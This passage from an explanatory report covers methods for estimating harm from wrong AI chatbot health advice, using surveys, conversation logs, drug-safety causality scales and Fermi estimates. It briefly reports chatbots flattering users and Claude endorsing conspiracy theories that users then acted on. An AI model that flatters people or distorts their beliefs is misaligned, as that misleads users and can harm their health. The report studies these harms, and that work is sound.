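People might follow wrong advice less often than sound advice because other sources sometimes contradict it, as when a leaflet gives a different dose or a pharmacist questions it. But they might follow it more often if it is what they hoped to hear, such as that a symptom needs no appointment. In the trial, participants were somewhat more likely to follow advice they found surprising, and more likely to follow it when the chatbot had flattered them. The researchers did not vary surprise or flattery, so these are only associations,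 but they give no reason to expect people to reject strange advice. In the Oxford-led trial by Bean and colleagues described earlier, people were also poor at telling a chatbot's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones.

Which effect is larger probably depends on the error, because a dose printed on the box is easier to check than a false reassurance about a headache. An investigator should therefore measure how often people acted on the particular wrong answer, and use the trial mainly as evidence that the share could be substantial.

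### What the American surveys asked

Surveys cover people's ordinary use of chatbots, but their questions differ in ways that headlines tend to hide. Raynes and Maese reported Gallup's results on skipped visits, and KFF asked users whether they had followed up with a professional. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 why they use chatbots for health. Fierce Pharma's *AI medical advice changes care decisions of most users* reported the results of a survey of more than 1,000 people by eHealth, a company that helps Americans find health insurance.

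| Survey | What respondents reported | Base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raynes and Maese (Gallup) | Skipping a provider visit because of AI advice, past 30 days | 2,407 recent users | 14% |
| KFF | Not following up with a doctor after asking AI about physical health, past year | 407 users | 42% |
| KFF | Not following up with a professional after asking AI about mental health, past year | 234 users | 58% |
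| Pew Research Center | Ever using chatbots to help decide whether to see a provider | 1,919 chatbot users | 29% |
| Fierce Pharma (eHealth) | Deciding against seeking care because of AI advice | People who had asked AI for medical advice | 36% |

Only the Gallup question, published in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, comes close to the definition used here. Gallup asked whether there had been a time when respondents did not see a provider "you otherwise would have seen because of" the information or advice they got from AI. This wording covers both the cause of the decision and what the person would have done otherwise. But it relies on people's own judgement of what they would have done, and it covers only skipped visits, so someone who took the wrong dose and kept every appointment would answer no.

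KFF's figures are much higher, but they don't show why people did not see a doctor. KFF found that 29% of adults had asked AI about physical health in the past year. If 42% of those did not follow up with a doctor, they make up about 12% of all adults, or roughly 32 million people. Some of them may never have needed a doctor, such as a person who asked a chatbot which foods contain iron. Counting them all as having skipped the doctor because of AI would give more than twice Gallup's figure, partly because KFF asked about a year and Gallup about a month.

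Pew found that 15% of all adults use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). KFF found 16% for a similar question about the past year. The two surveys roughly agree on how many people ask, but Pew's question doesn't cover what people did afterward, and the chatbot may have told many of them to see a doctor.

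The eHealth results are the most dramatic. Besides the 36% who decided against care, almost two-thirds of those who had asked AI for medical advice said they had acted on it without consulting a doctor. Fierce Pharma gives neither the questions' exact wording nor the period covered, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap with Gallup reflects real behaviour. Until eHealth's questions are available, Gallup's 14% deserves more weight.

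### Where Gallup's 14 million comes from

Gallup's projection of 14 million people implies a base of about 100 million. That is well above the 66 million people, or 25% of adults, who had used AI for health advice according to West Health.

Gallup and West Health do not appear to have published an explanation, but their data pages suggest one. The skipped-visit question has a sample size of 2,407, which is 43% of the 5,660 people surveyed. According to West Health-Gallup's *Methodology*, sample sizes on these pages are unweighted, while percentages are weighted to match the population. The 43% is therefore only a rough guide, but it is far above 25%.

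Dividing one set of figures by another on the same topics gives a better estimate of the share of adults who are recent users. West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about* gives the first set, which appear to be shares of all respondents for the past 30 days. The press release gives the second set, which are shares of recent users.

| Topic | All respondents | Recent users | Implied share of adults who are recent users |
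|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition or exercise | 24% | 59% | 41% |
| Physical symptoms | 23% | 58% | 40% |
| A diagnosis or medical condition | 15% | 38% | 39% |
| Mental health or emotional concerns | 10% | 24% | 42% |

If about 40% of adults are recent users, the base is around 105 million people, and 14% of that is just under 15 million. This is close to Gallup's figure of 14 million, and Gallup rounded every percentage, which can explain the difference. The projection probably has no arithmetic mistake.

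More people seem to have used AI for health in the past month than have ever used it for health, most likely because Gallup asked two different questions. Someone who says no when asked about "healthcare information or advice" may say yes when a list mentions nutrition or exercise. If so, the 14 million comes from a broader group than the 66 million. Using the 66 million as the base would lower the estimate from 14 million to about 9 million. Sampling error matters less, because the margin of error on the 14% is about 2 percentage points, or roughly 2 million people, if the survey's design affects this question as much as it affects the whole sample.

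Even 14 million does not estimate how many people acted on wrong advice, since much of the advice may have been right.

### Why logs rarely show action

Providers might look in the conversations themselves for evidence that people acted on advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot could distort a user's beliefs, take over their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of distorting a user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

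The researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, mainly measured the potential for such effects because the data often do not show what users did. Privacy restrictions also limited them to single transcripts, so they could detect an action only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation.

Some users acted on what Claude told them. A few sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". Others adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed and took real-world action as a result. In some romantic coaching conversations of 50 to more than 100 exchanges, users kept returning for the next message to send, but Sharma and colleagues wrote only that people "appear to" have used the scripts word for word.

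A person who asks about a dose has much less reason to come back. They read the answer and take the tablets. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 people who acted in the invented case later mentioned it in the same chat. A search of the logs would find only those 60, or 2%, and they would probably differ from the rest. They might have returned because they felt ill, or because the medicine had worked and they had another question. Nobody could tell from the logs alone that the 60 should be multiplied by 50 to get the right total.

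Logs more often contain intentions, such as a user writing that they will take the tablets tonight. In the UK trial, participants who said straight after the chat that they intended to follow the advice were considerably more likely to report weeks later that they had. But people change their minds, and some thank a chatbot and then ignore its advice. A stated intention should therefore raise the estimated probability that the person acted, but it should not be counted as an action.

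### People who never learned that the advice was wrong

Asking people whether they have acted on wrong advice does not solve the problem, because someone who took the wrong dose without ill effects may never find out that it was wrong and will truthfully answer no. Satisfaction is no guide either, because a person can be satisfied with a wrong answer for as long as it seems right. In KFF's poll, 92% of those who had asked AI about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers' quality, and Kikuchi and colleagues found that 95% of chatbot health users considered the information at least somewhat helpful. In a later KFF poll, most people who used AI or social media for health information were confident that they could tell true from false, and few took steps to check.

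The figure of 11% for unsafe advice in West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information* has a related weakness. Gallup asked people whether an AI tool had ever recommended something "that you thought was unsafe", and 11% said yes while another 20% were not sure. Some of the 11% may have been alarmed by safe advice, so the figure is not a lower bound on how many people received unsafe advice. People who thought the advice was unsafe also presumably tended not to follow it, so their answers are poor evidence about people who followed wrong advice in good faith.

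Asking only people who have discovered the error also distorts the estimated risk of harm. In the invented case, 150 of the 3,000 people who acted on the advice were harmed. Suppose 60% of those 150 later learned that the dose was wrong, because a doctor asked about it, but only 4% of the other 2,850 did. Even if everyone answered honestly, the survey would find only 90 harmed people and 114 unharmed ones. It would miss 93% of the people who acted and put the risk of harm at 44%, when the true figure is 5%.

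### A better survey

A better survey would let the investigator judge whether the advice was wrong. Respondents would report what they asked the chatbot, what dose it gave and what they then took, with a screenshot of the answer where possible. The investigator would compare the chatbot's dose with the leaflet in force at the time, as in the previous section.

Such a survey needs a list of people who asked about the medicine. Even if all 40,000 people in the invented case lived in the United States, a general poll the size of Gallup's would on average include fewer than one of them. The provider could instead invite a random sample of the accounts that asked. If 1,000 of the 40,000 took part, about 75 would have acted on the wrong dose, and the estimate would be 3,000 people, give or take about 650. If the provider still knew who had received the wrong answer, it could survey 1,000 of those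 10,000 and reduce the margin to less than 300. Both margins assume that everyone invited responds and answers accurately.

To find out what people would have done without the chatbot's advice, the survey should ask what dose they had in mind before consulting it. It should also ask whether they spoke to a doctor or pharmacist and, if so, whether this was before or after they took the medicine. KFF's question about following up afterwards cannot distinguish people who were corrected in time from those who sought help once they felt ill.

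Putting the same questions to people who were told the right dose would provide a useful but imperfect check. Suppose 35% of the wrongly advised group took four tablets, including the 5% of the group who had already planned to. Among people who received the right answer, 5% had also planned to take four, but the chatbot talked most of them out of it and only 2% did so. Subtracting 2% from 35% gives 33%, or 3,300 people. This is 300 too many, because the definition calls for a comparison with no advice, not with right advice. The question about earlier plans gives the 5% that should be subtracted instead, provided that people remember their plans correctly.

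It would be better to ask people what they took before telling them the dose was dangerous, because the news may change how they remember their own behaviour. But some may still be taking it, so if there is any immediate danger, the warning has to come first. Otherwise, a provider could put two short questions on the screen immediately before the warning, or warn everyone first and accept less reliable answers. The survey should also allow relatives to respond, since some people who acted on the advice may be too ill to answer or may have died.

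## When harm counts as caused by the advice

Harm counts as caused by the advice if it would not have happened, or would have been less severe, without that advice. In the invented case, suppose too much of the medicine makes people dizzy, and the harm is a serious fall. About 1% of people on the medicine would have such a fall in any 60 days even without the wrong advice. Of the 3,000 people who acted on the wrong dose, 180 had a serious fall in the 60 days after they asked. About 30 of those 180 would have fallen anyway, so the advice caused about 150 falls. The other 30 people also took too many tablets before they fell, and many of them would understandably blame the chatbot.

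As before, the investigator compares what happened with what would have happened if the user had received no advice, rather than good advice. Suppose a user with a dangerous headache had already decided to stay at home, and the chatbot did not tell them to go to hospital. Under this definition, the chatbot did not cause the harm, because the user would have stayed at home anyway. An investigator who also wants to count missed chances to help, like this one, should count them separately.

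A harm can have more than one cause. If a chatbot gave a patient the wrong dose, a pharmacist saw it but didn't question it, and the patient fell, the fall may have been avoidable if either the chatbot or the pharmacist had acted correctly. If so, separate counts of falls caused by chatbots and by pharmacists would both include it, and adding them would count it twice.

### Gross and net harm

Gross harm is all the harm that the advice caused. Net harm is gross harm minus the harm that the system's advice prevented. In the previous section's example, 5% of the 30,000 people given the right dose had planned to take four tablets, but only 2% did so after asking. The right answers therefore stopped 900 people from taking too much. If 5% of those 900 would have fallen as a result of taking too much, the chatbot prevented 45 falls, and its net harm was 105 falls instead of 150.

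Whether the gross or net figure is more useful depends on the decision. A provider that can correct the wrong answers without losing the right ones should use the gross figure, because the correction would prevent 150 falls. A regulator deciding whether to shut down the whole chatbot needs the net figure, because a shutdown would also remove the right answers. The gross figure is the relevant one for compensation, because sparing 45 other people a fall does not reduce the harm to the 150 who fell.

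Net figures can also hide harm. The UK trial described earlier found that personal advice from GPT-4o did not improve people's well-being, but that average could combine gains for some people with losses for others. Prevented harm is much harder to count, since nobody reports a fall that did not happen. Investigators should therefore publish the gross figure alongside any net figure.

### How drug safety specialists judge a single case

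Drug safety specialists have long had to decide whether a medicine caused a particular patient's illness. One widely used system comes from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which works with the World Health Organization (WHO). The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment* sets out six categories:

| Category | Main criteria, shortened |
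|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no other disease or drug explains the event; plausible response to stopping the drug; a specific, recognised disorder; the reaction returns on re-exposure, if that test is necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable timing; other causes unlikely; reasonable response to stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another disease or drug could also explain the event |
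| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable; other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data or is still examining it |
| Unassessable | Information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

Most reports are rated "possible" or "probable" because doctors can rarely justify giving a patient a suspect drug again to see whether the reaction returns.

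The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, replaces the overall judgement with ten questions. LiverTox, a US government reference work on liver injury caused by drugs, gives the scoring. A reaction that began after the patient took the drug adds 2 points, and one that began before subtracts 1. Ruling out other causes adds 2 points, while finding one subtracts 1. Improvement after stopping the drug adds 1 point. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and 0 or less "doubtful".

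Assessors don't always agree on the score. In the original test on 63 cases, agreement was between 0.64 and 0.71 on the scale used earlier for automated graders. When two reviewers later used the score on 225 cases of suspected liver injury, agreement was only 0.17. *Evaluation of inter-rater agreement between three causality assessment methods used in pharmacovigilance* notes that experts regard no available method as a gold standard.

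The categories also don't correspond to probabilities. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre warns that its system can't prove a link or accurately measure how likely one is, so an investigator can't treat "probable" as, say, 75% and add up the cases to estimate a total.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

The case of the 60-year-old man mentioned earlier, who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT, shows how these criteria apply to AI advice. His physicians described the case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). We have to judge both whether bromide made him ill and whether the chatbot led him to take it.

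The evidence for the first link is strong. The man had no psychiatric history and had used sodium bromide for three months when he came to the emergency department, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the reference range. A cautious assessor might score bromide on the Naranjo scale like this:

| Question | Answer | Points |
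|---|---|---|
| Have earlier reports established this reaction? | Yes, bromide poisoning was well known in the early 20th century | 1 |
| Did the illness begin after exposure? | Yes | 2 |
| Did it improve after he stopped? | Yes, during three weeks in hospital | 1 |
| Was the level in his blood toxic? | Yes | 1 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the illness? | Yes, laboratory results and direct observation | 1 |
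| Could something else have caused it? | Not completely ruled out | 0 |
| Remaining four questions | Not tested, not known or no | 0 |

Bromide almost certainly made the man ill, but a total of 6 counts only as "probable". Other causes can't be ruled out because his very restrictive diet had left him short of vitamins, including B12, and a lack of B12 can cause psychiatric symptoms. His recovery is also slightly ambiguous, since he received an antipsychotic and intravenous fluids as well as stopping the bromide. But he was still well two weeks after leaving hospital, when he was no longer taking the antipsychotic. A more generous assessor could reach 10, or "definite", by treating other causes as excluded and using a rule that awards the re-exposure points when a reaction is well established and repeating it would be unethical.

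The second link is much weaker. The man said he bought the bromide after consulting ChatGPT, so the timing fits. But he had already read about the dangers of table salt and decided to remove chloride from his diet as an experiment, partly because he had studied nutrition at college. He might have found bromide on another website. Stopping the bromide tested whether it was poisoning him, but couldn't show whether he would have taken it without the chatbot. The chatbot's role probably rates no higher than "possible" under the WHO-UMC criteria.

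The patient's physicians did not have the conversation log, so they did not know what he had asked or what ChatGPT had answered. Based on the dates, they thought he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. He recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, but they thought this probably referred to other purposes, such as cleaning. If ChatGPT had clearly recommended bromide only for cleaning, its answer might have been correct and he might have misapplied it. But telling him that bromide could replace chloride would have been dangerously wrong if he had explained that he wanted to eat it.

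The physicians asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, and its answer included bromide. The answer included a statement that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account more believable but doesn't establish what he saw, for the reasons given earlier about replaying old questions. The original log could have settled whether the advice was wrong, but it might not have shown what he would have done without it.

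This case was unusually easy to investigate because bromide poisoning is now rare and a blood test can confirm it. Falls are harder to attribute because they have dozens of causes. An assessor examining the 180 falls in the invented case one at a time might well rate nearly all of them "possible", because people on the medicine also fall when they take the right dose. The investigator has to compare groups to find out that the advice caused 150 of them. Even in drug safety, it usually takes more than one report to identify a new side effect, according to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*.

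### Counting extra cases

The simplest group comparison subtracts the expected number of events from the observed number:

excess = observed − people × background rate.

For the 3,000 who acted, this is 180 − 3,000 × 1% = 150. Dividing the excess by the observed number gives the attributable share, the proportion of cases due to the exposure. Here it is 150/180, or 83%. If *RR* is the relative risk, meaning the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it, the same share is

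attributable share = (*RR* − 1)/*RR*.

The people who acted had six times the usual risk, which again gives 5/6, or 83%.

This method doesn't identify which 150 people the advice harmed. It can also miss harm that doesn't add to the number of falls, such as when a person would have fallen anyway but broke a hip because the extra tablets made the fall worse. The invented case assumes this happened to nobody.

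Most of the difficulty is in finding the right background rate. A national rate may be too low, because people who ask a chatbot about a dose may be frailer than others on the medicine, or newer to it. A better comparison might be the people who asked the same chatbot and got the right answer. Suppose 30,000 people got the right answer and 300 of them, or 1%, fell, while 250 of the 10,000 who got the wrong dose fell. At a rate of 1%, the investigator would expect 100 falls among the 10,000, which leaves an excess of 150. The investigator can estimate this excess without knowing who acted on the advice.

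This comparison works best if chance decided who got the wrong answer. The invented chatbot in an earlier example was wrong much more often when users mentioned a tablet strength. If those users were also more likely to fall, the investigator should look only among them, comparing people who got wrong answers with people who got right ones. The comparison also assumes that right answers prevented no falls. If they prevented some, the fall rate among people who received them would be below the background rate, and the estimated excess would be too high. Comparing everyone who asked with similar people who did not would instead give the net harm, which would be 105 if the chatbot had prevented 45 falls.

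### The rofecoxib estimate

Merck began selling rofecoxib, a painkiller for arthritis, under the name Vioxx in 1999. It withdrew the drug in September 2004 after a trial called APPROVe found that people taking it were about twice as likely to have a heart attack or stroke as people taking a placebo. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), by David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration and colleagues, estimated that the drug had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

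The paper's main study used records from Kaiser Permanente, a health organisation with about 6 million members in California. The researchers compared 8,143 members who had a heart attack or sudden cardiac death with 31,496 similar members who had not, and checked prescription records to see which painkillers each was taking at the time. The odds of serious heart disease were 1.59 times as high with rofecoxib as with celecoxib, a rival drug (95% interval 1.10 to 2.32).

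For the national estimate, however, Graham and colleagues took their relative risks from two Merck trials. In one, VIGOR, people on a high dose had about five times the risk of a heart attack. In APPROVe, people on the standard dose had about twice the risk. The calculation is

excess cases = years of use × background rate × (*RR* − 1).

US pharmacies dispensed an estimated 106.7 million rofecoxib prescriptions, of which 17.6% were for the high dose. Earlier studies of people on this type of painkiller suggested a background rate of 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 people per year. The table uses the lower rate and an assumed average prescription length of 25 days, because that length reproduces the published range.

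| Step | High dose | Standard dose |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 18.8 million | 87.9 million |
| Years of use | 1.29 million | 6.02 million |
| Heart attacks expected without the drug | 10,200 | 47,600 |
| Relative risk | 5 | 2 |
| Excess cases | 40,600 | 47,600 |

The total is about 88,000, or about 139,000 with the higher background rate. The published range therefore reflects only uncertainty about the background rate, as if the relative risks were known exactly, so it is not a 95% interval.

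Graham had already presented almost the same range to the US Senate in November 2004. Steven Galson, who ran the FDA's drug centre, called the estimates "irresponsible" and "junk science", according to KFF Health News' *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published*. Pink Sheet's *Merck, FDA Dispute Safety Reviewer’s Estimate Of Vioxx-Related Events* reports that Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said nobody could estimate the number of cases from the available data. Sandra Kweder, another FDA official, told the Senate Finance Committee that "these are not real deaths" but the product of a mathematical model built on assumptions. Any estimate of excess cases depends on a model of this kind, so the important question is whether the assumptions were reasonable.

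One disputed assumption was the relative risk of 5. VIGOR had no placebo group and compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen might have protected people's hearts, which would have made rofecoxib look worse than it was. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist, told the senators that even if naproxen protected people as well as aspirin does, rofecoxib would still have raised the risk by about 380%. The Kaiser study found no sign that naproxen protected the heart. Merck's objection could justify lowering the relative risk somewhat, but not dismissing the estimate.

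A more serious problem is how long people took the drug. In APPROVe, 45 people on rofecoxib and 25 on placebo had a cardiovascular event, and the difference became statistically significant only after 18 months. If the standard dose was harmless until then, most prescriptions for it may have caused no heart attacks, and the estimate is much too high. Graham and colleagues gave two replies. The better one is that the trial was too small to detect an earlier difference. The other is that people in the Kaiser study who had a heart attack on the standard dose had taken it for an average of only 113 days, which is weak evidence because some of them would have had a heart attack anyway.

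The choice of study also made a large difference. The Kaiser study found odds ratios of 3.00 for the high dose and 1.23 for the standard dose, compared with people who had stopped taking such painkillers. The same calculation with these ratios gives about 31,000 to 49,000 excess cases, roughly a third of the published range. These figures are also uncertain, because the high-dose result relied on 18 people and the interval for the standard dose included no effect. An earlier FDA memo by Graham, summarised by PNHP, a US doctors' organisation, had estimated 27,785 extra cases between 1999 and 2003 compared with celecoxib. Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, called that number extremely conservative and preferred the trial results, partly because the FDA regarded trials as the best evidence. The evidence seems good enough to conclude that the drug harmed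 tens of thousands of people, but not to choose between estimates as far apart as 30,000 and 140,000.

Kweder also objected that the estimate ignored the drug's benefit, since rofecoxib was easier on the stomach than older painkillers. Gilmartin told the senators that about 15,000 Americans a year died of bleeding linked to painkillers of this general type. Graham's figure did count only the harm. Subtracting the benefit matters more for rofecoxib than for a chatbot whose wrong answers a provider can correct, because the same tablet caused the heart attacks and spared the stomach. Psaty thought it conceivable that, among the patients who actually used rofecoxib, the heart attacks it caused outnumbered the stomach problems it prevented.

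Even this flawed estimate was possible only because prescriptions were recorded. National data showed how much the drug was used, and Kaiser Permanente could match each member's prescriptions with their hospital admissions. There is no equivalent record of everyone who took four tablets a day because of the invented chatbot's answer.

### Comparing people with themselves

A self-controlled study compares each person's exposed and unexposed periods. Age, sex, genes and long-standing illnesses are the same in both, so they can't explain a difference between the periods. Some versions need data only on people who had the event, which saves a lot of work when events are rare.

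For the invented case, an investigator could compare falls in the 60 days before people asked the chatbot with falls in the 60 days after. If the background rate was 1% throughout, the 40,000 people would have had about 400 falls before and 550 after, an excess of 150. But people often ask about a dose because they have just started taking a medicine, which may make them unsteady even at the right dose. If their rate before asking was only 0.5%, the investigator would find 200 falls before and 550 after, and would blame the chatbot for 350.

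A comparison with the people who received the right answer can correct this error. Among those 30,000 people, falls would have risen from 150 to 300, an increase equal to 0.5% of the group. Among the 10,000 who received the wrong dose, falls would have risen from 50 to 250. The same 0.5% increase accounts for 50 of these 200 additional falls, which leaves the correct figure of 150.

Other problems are harder to fix. A person may ask about the dose because they have just fallen, which adds falls to the period before the question. Someone who dies in a fall cannot ask afterward, so fatal falls are missing from that period. Self-controlled studies suit sudden events that soon follow a brief exposure, so they would work badly for a cancer diagnosed two years after a chatbot dismissed the symptoms.

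### Before and after a model changes

An investigator who doesn't know which people asked the AI for advice can compare the rate of harm in the whole population before and after a provider releases or withdraws a faulty model. If people taking the medicine began falling more often when the invented chatbot started giving the wrong dose, and the rate returned to normal when the provider corrected it 60 days later, the advice would be a plausible cause. An increase that reverses after the correction is more convincing than an increase alone, because a long-term trend is unlikely to reverse on the date of the correction.

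Something else may still have changed at the same time. Icy weather can increase falls, and so can a new prescribing guideline that puts frailer people on the medicine. The investigator can check for some of these changes by looking at falls among people on a similar medicine that the chatbot's error did not affect. Providers also tend to release models gradually and change them often, which makes it harder to tell when the error started and stopped.

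### What can be detected depends on knowing who was exposed

The biggest weakness of a before-and-after comparison is that the harm may be tiny compared with ordinary variation. When events happen independently of one another, the count varies by chance with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of about the square root of the expected number. About 95% of counts fall within two standard deviations of the expected number. Suppose 4 million people take the medicine in the invented case:

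| Group the investigator can identify | People | Falls expected | Chance spread | Falls observed | Excess divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on the wrong dose | 3,000 | 30 | 5 | 180 | 27 |
| Received the wrong dose | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 250 | 15 |
| Asked about the medicine | 40,000 | 400 | 20 | 550 | 7.5 |
| Took the medicine | 4,000,000 | 40,000 | 200 | 40,150 | 0.75 |

The advice caused 150 falls in every row. Chance would almost never produce an excess that large among the 40,000 people who asked, but it would do so more than a fifth of the time among all 4 million people on the medicine. An investigator looking at the larger group would therefore have no reason to suspect the chatbot. The advice would have to cause at least 400 falls to stand out clearly in that group.

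An error in the background rate distorts the estimate even more. If the true rate was 1% but the investigator used 1.1%, the expected number of falls would be too high by 3 among the people who acted, by 40 among those who asked, and by 4,000 among everyone on the medicine, which is more than 26 times as large as the harm.

Very rare illnesses are an exception. If the wrong dose caused a condition that normally affected one person in a million over 60 days, the investigator would expect 4 cases among the 4 million, and 150 extra cases would be obvious without a list of users. Most harm from bad advice probably involves problems such as falls, heart attacks, late diagnoses and debts, which are common among people who have never used a chatbot.

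For these common harms, a health agency that has hospital records but no list of users can use only the bottom row of the table. The provider may know who asked but not who fell. To use any other row, someone would have to link the provider's records to the hospital records person by person, as Kaiser Permanente could do with prescriptions and hospital admissions.

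## Multiplying the steps when there are no logs

If nobody can link the provider's records to hospital records, and the provider has deleted the conversations, an investigator can still estimate each step from question to harm separately and multiply the results. For the invented case, this gives

people who asked × share given the wrong dose × share of those who acted × share of those harmed

= 40,000 × 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 150.

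The four figures can come from unrelated sources. The provider may still know how many people asked. The investigator could replay typical questions to estimate how often the chatbot gave the wrong dose, survey users to estimate how many acted on it, and use medical studies to estimate how often that dose causes a serious fall. None of this requires a record of a real case, so the method can be used when most others can't. But one wrong figure can make the result wrong. The English estimate that missed breast screening shortened up to 270 lives seems to have come from a calculation of this kind, and its first figure was wrong.

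Scientists call such a calculation a Fermi estimate, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes one for AI systems that combines the failure rate on a benchmark, how common the situation is in real use, and how severe each harm is. Benchmarks supply only the failure rate. The paper's worked example, on copyright, is meant only as an illustration, to the nearest power of ten.

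Leaving out a step has the same effect as setting its share to 100%. In February 2026 the startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, on 4,326 questions and found 91% of the answers accurate. Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, combined the error rate with more than 5 trillion searches a year to get "tens of millions" of wrong answers an hour, which works out to about 51 million. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that only half of all searches produce a summary, which reduces the figure to about 26 million. Google's objection that the test questions were not what people actually search for applies to both figures. Both calculations also leave out whether anyone believed the answer.

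### How the uncertainties combine

Suppose the investigator of the dosing error thinks the number of people who asked could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the share given the wrong dose and the share who acted on it could each be wrong by a factor of 2, and the share harmed could be wrong by a factor of 3. As before, a factor of 2 means a 95% range from half the estimate to double it.

If all four figures were too low or too high by their full factors, the result would be wrong by 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 18 times, and the range would run from 8 people to 2,700. That is unlikely if the errors are independent, because some figures will usually be too high while others are too low. To allow for this, the investigator can work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into an addition:

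ln(harmed) = ln(asked) + ln(share wrong) + ln(share acted) + ln(share harmed).

When independent errors add up, their combined spread is the square root of the sum of their squares. The combined factor is therefore

exp √[(ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 3)²] ≈ 4.6,

where exp reverses the logarithm. Dividing and multiplying 150 by 4.6 gives a range of 33 to 690 people.

The share harmed accounts for just over half of the sum of squares, so better information about it would narrow the range most. If the provider disclosed exactly how many people asked, the range would narrow only slightly, to 34 to 650. If a good medical study reduced the uncertainty in the share harmed from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the range would narrow to 48 to 470.

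The range also extends 540 above the estimate but only 117 below it. The formula treats 150 as the median, with the true number equally likely to be higher or lower. The average of the possible values is higher, about 200, because the high values are much further from 150 than the low ones. An insurer setting aside money for many episodes like this one should use the average.

Investigators often get the range by simulation instead. A computer picks a random value from each figure's range, multiplies the four values and records the result. One round might give 52,000 × 18% × 41% × 3% = 115 people, and the next 35,000 × 34% × 22% × 11% = 288. After perhaps 100,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the range. With the assumptions above, this again gives 33 to 690.

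Simulation is more useful when the formula doesn't fit. A share of 70% can't double, so its range must stop at 100%. Two figures from the same unrepresentative survey may be wrong in the same direction, and the computer can then draw them together instead of separately. The investigator can also discard any round whose estimate falls below the number of confirmed cases, as Mengesha and colleagues do with cases from incident databases. With 9 confirmed cases in the invented example, this would remove only about one round in 6,500.

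*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) uses simulation to show how much a single answer can leave out. In its example, the chance that a star has intelligent life is the product of nine factors of 0.1, or one in a billion. Since the galaxy has many billions of stars, it would seem almost certain to contain other civilisations. But if each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the average of each is still 0.1, yet half of the simulated products fall below about one in 11 billion, and some are so low that an otherwise empty galaxy becomes quite likely. In the dosing case, an investigator who reported only "150 people" would leave out an 8% chance that fewer than 50 were harmed and an equal chance that more than 450 were.

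### Why averages cannot simply be multiplied

Even exact figures can give the wrong answer if they are averages over people who differ from one another. Change the invented case so that the 10,000 people given the wrong dose fall into two groups:

| | Sturdier people | Frailer people | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the wrong dose | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who acted on it | 50% | 10% | 30% |
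| Acted on it | 2,500 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Risk of harm from acting | 1% | 9% | 5% (simple average) |
| Came to harm | 25 | 45 | 70 |

Multiplying the averages gives 10,000 × 30% × 5% = 150, more than twice the true figure of 70. The people in most danger acted least often, perhaps because they were used to checking every change with a doctor. If the risks were reversed, so that the people who acted most often were the frailest, 230 people would be harmed, but the averages would still give 150.

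The general rule is

average of (acting × risk) = average acting × average risk + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the two vary together. It is −0.008 in the table, so the share harmed is 0.30 × 0.05 − 0.008 = 0.007, or 70 people in 10,000. An investigator can avoid the problem by making each share refer only to people who reached the previous step. The risk among the 3,000 who acted is 70/3,000, or 2.3%, and using that figure gives the right total. Unfortunately, published risks usually describe someone else, such as everyone who takes the medicine or patients who have already reached hospital.

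Another solution is to calculate each group separately and add the results. *Impact of Different Estimation Methods on Obesity-Attributable Mortality Levels and Trends* compares two formulas for estimating deaths from obesity. One uses an overall share of obese people and an overall relative risk, and the other sums over groups, such as age groups.

For AI advice, the type of question is probably one of the more important ways to divide people into groups. In the donated ChatGPT histories, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that 33% to 48% of conversations about symptoms or existing conditions contained a high-risk answer, compared with 8% to 12% of those seeking general health information. People may also be more likely to act on an answer about their own symptoms. If so, multiplying the average error rate by the average share who act would give too low a number. But with more groups, the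 investigator needs a separate figure for each and may have to guess more of them.

### An estimate for conversations about suicide

Mengesha and colleagues used this kind of calculation to estimate, as mentioned earlier, that in about 4 million conversations in 2025, US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and got a poor response.

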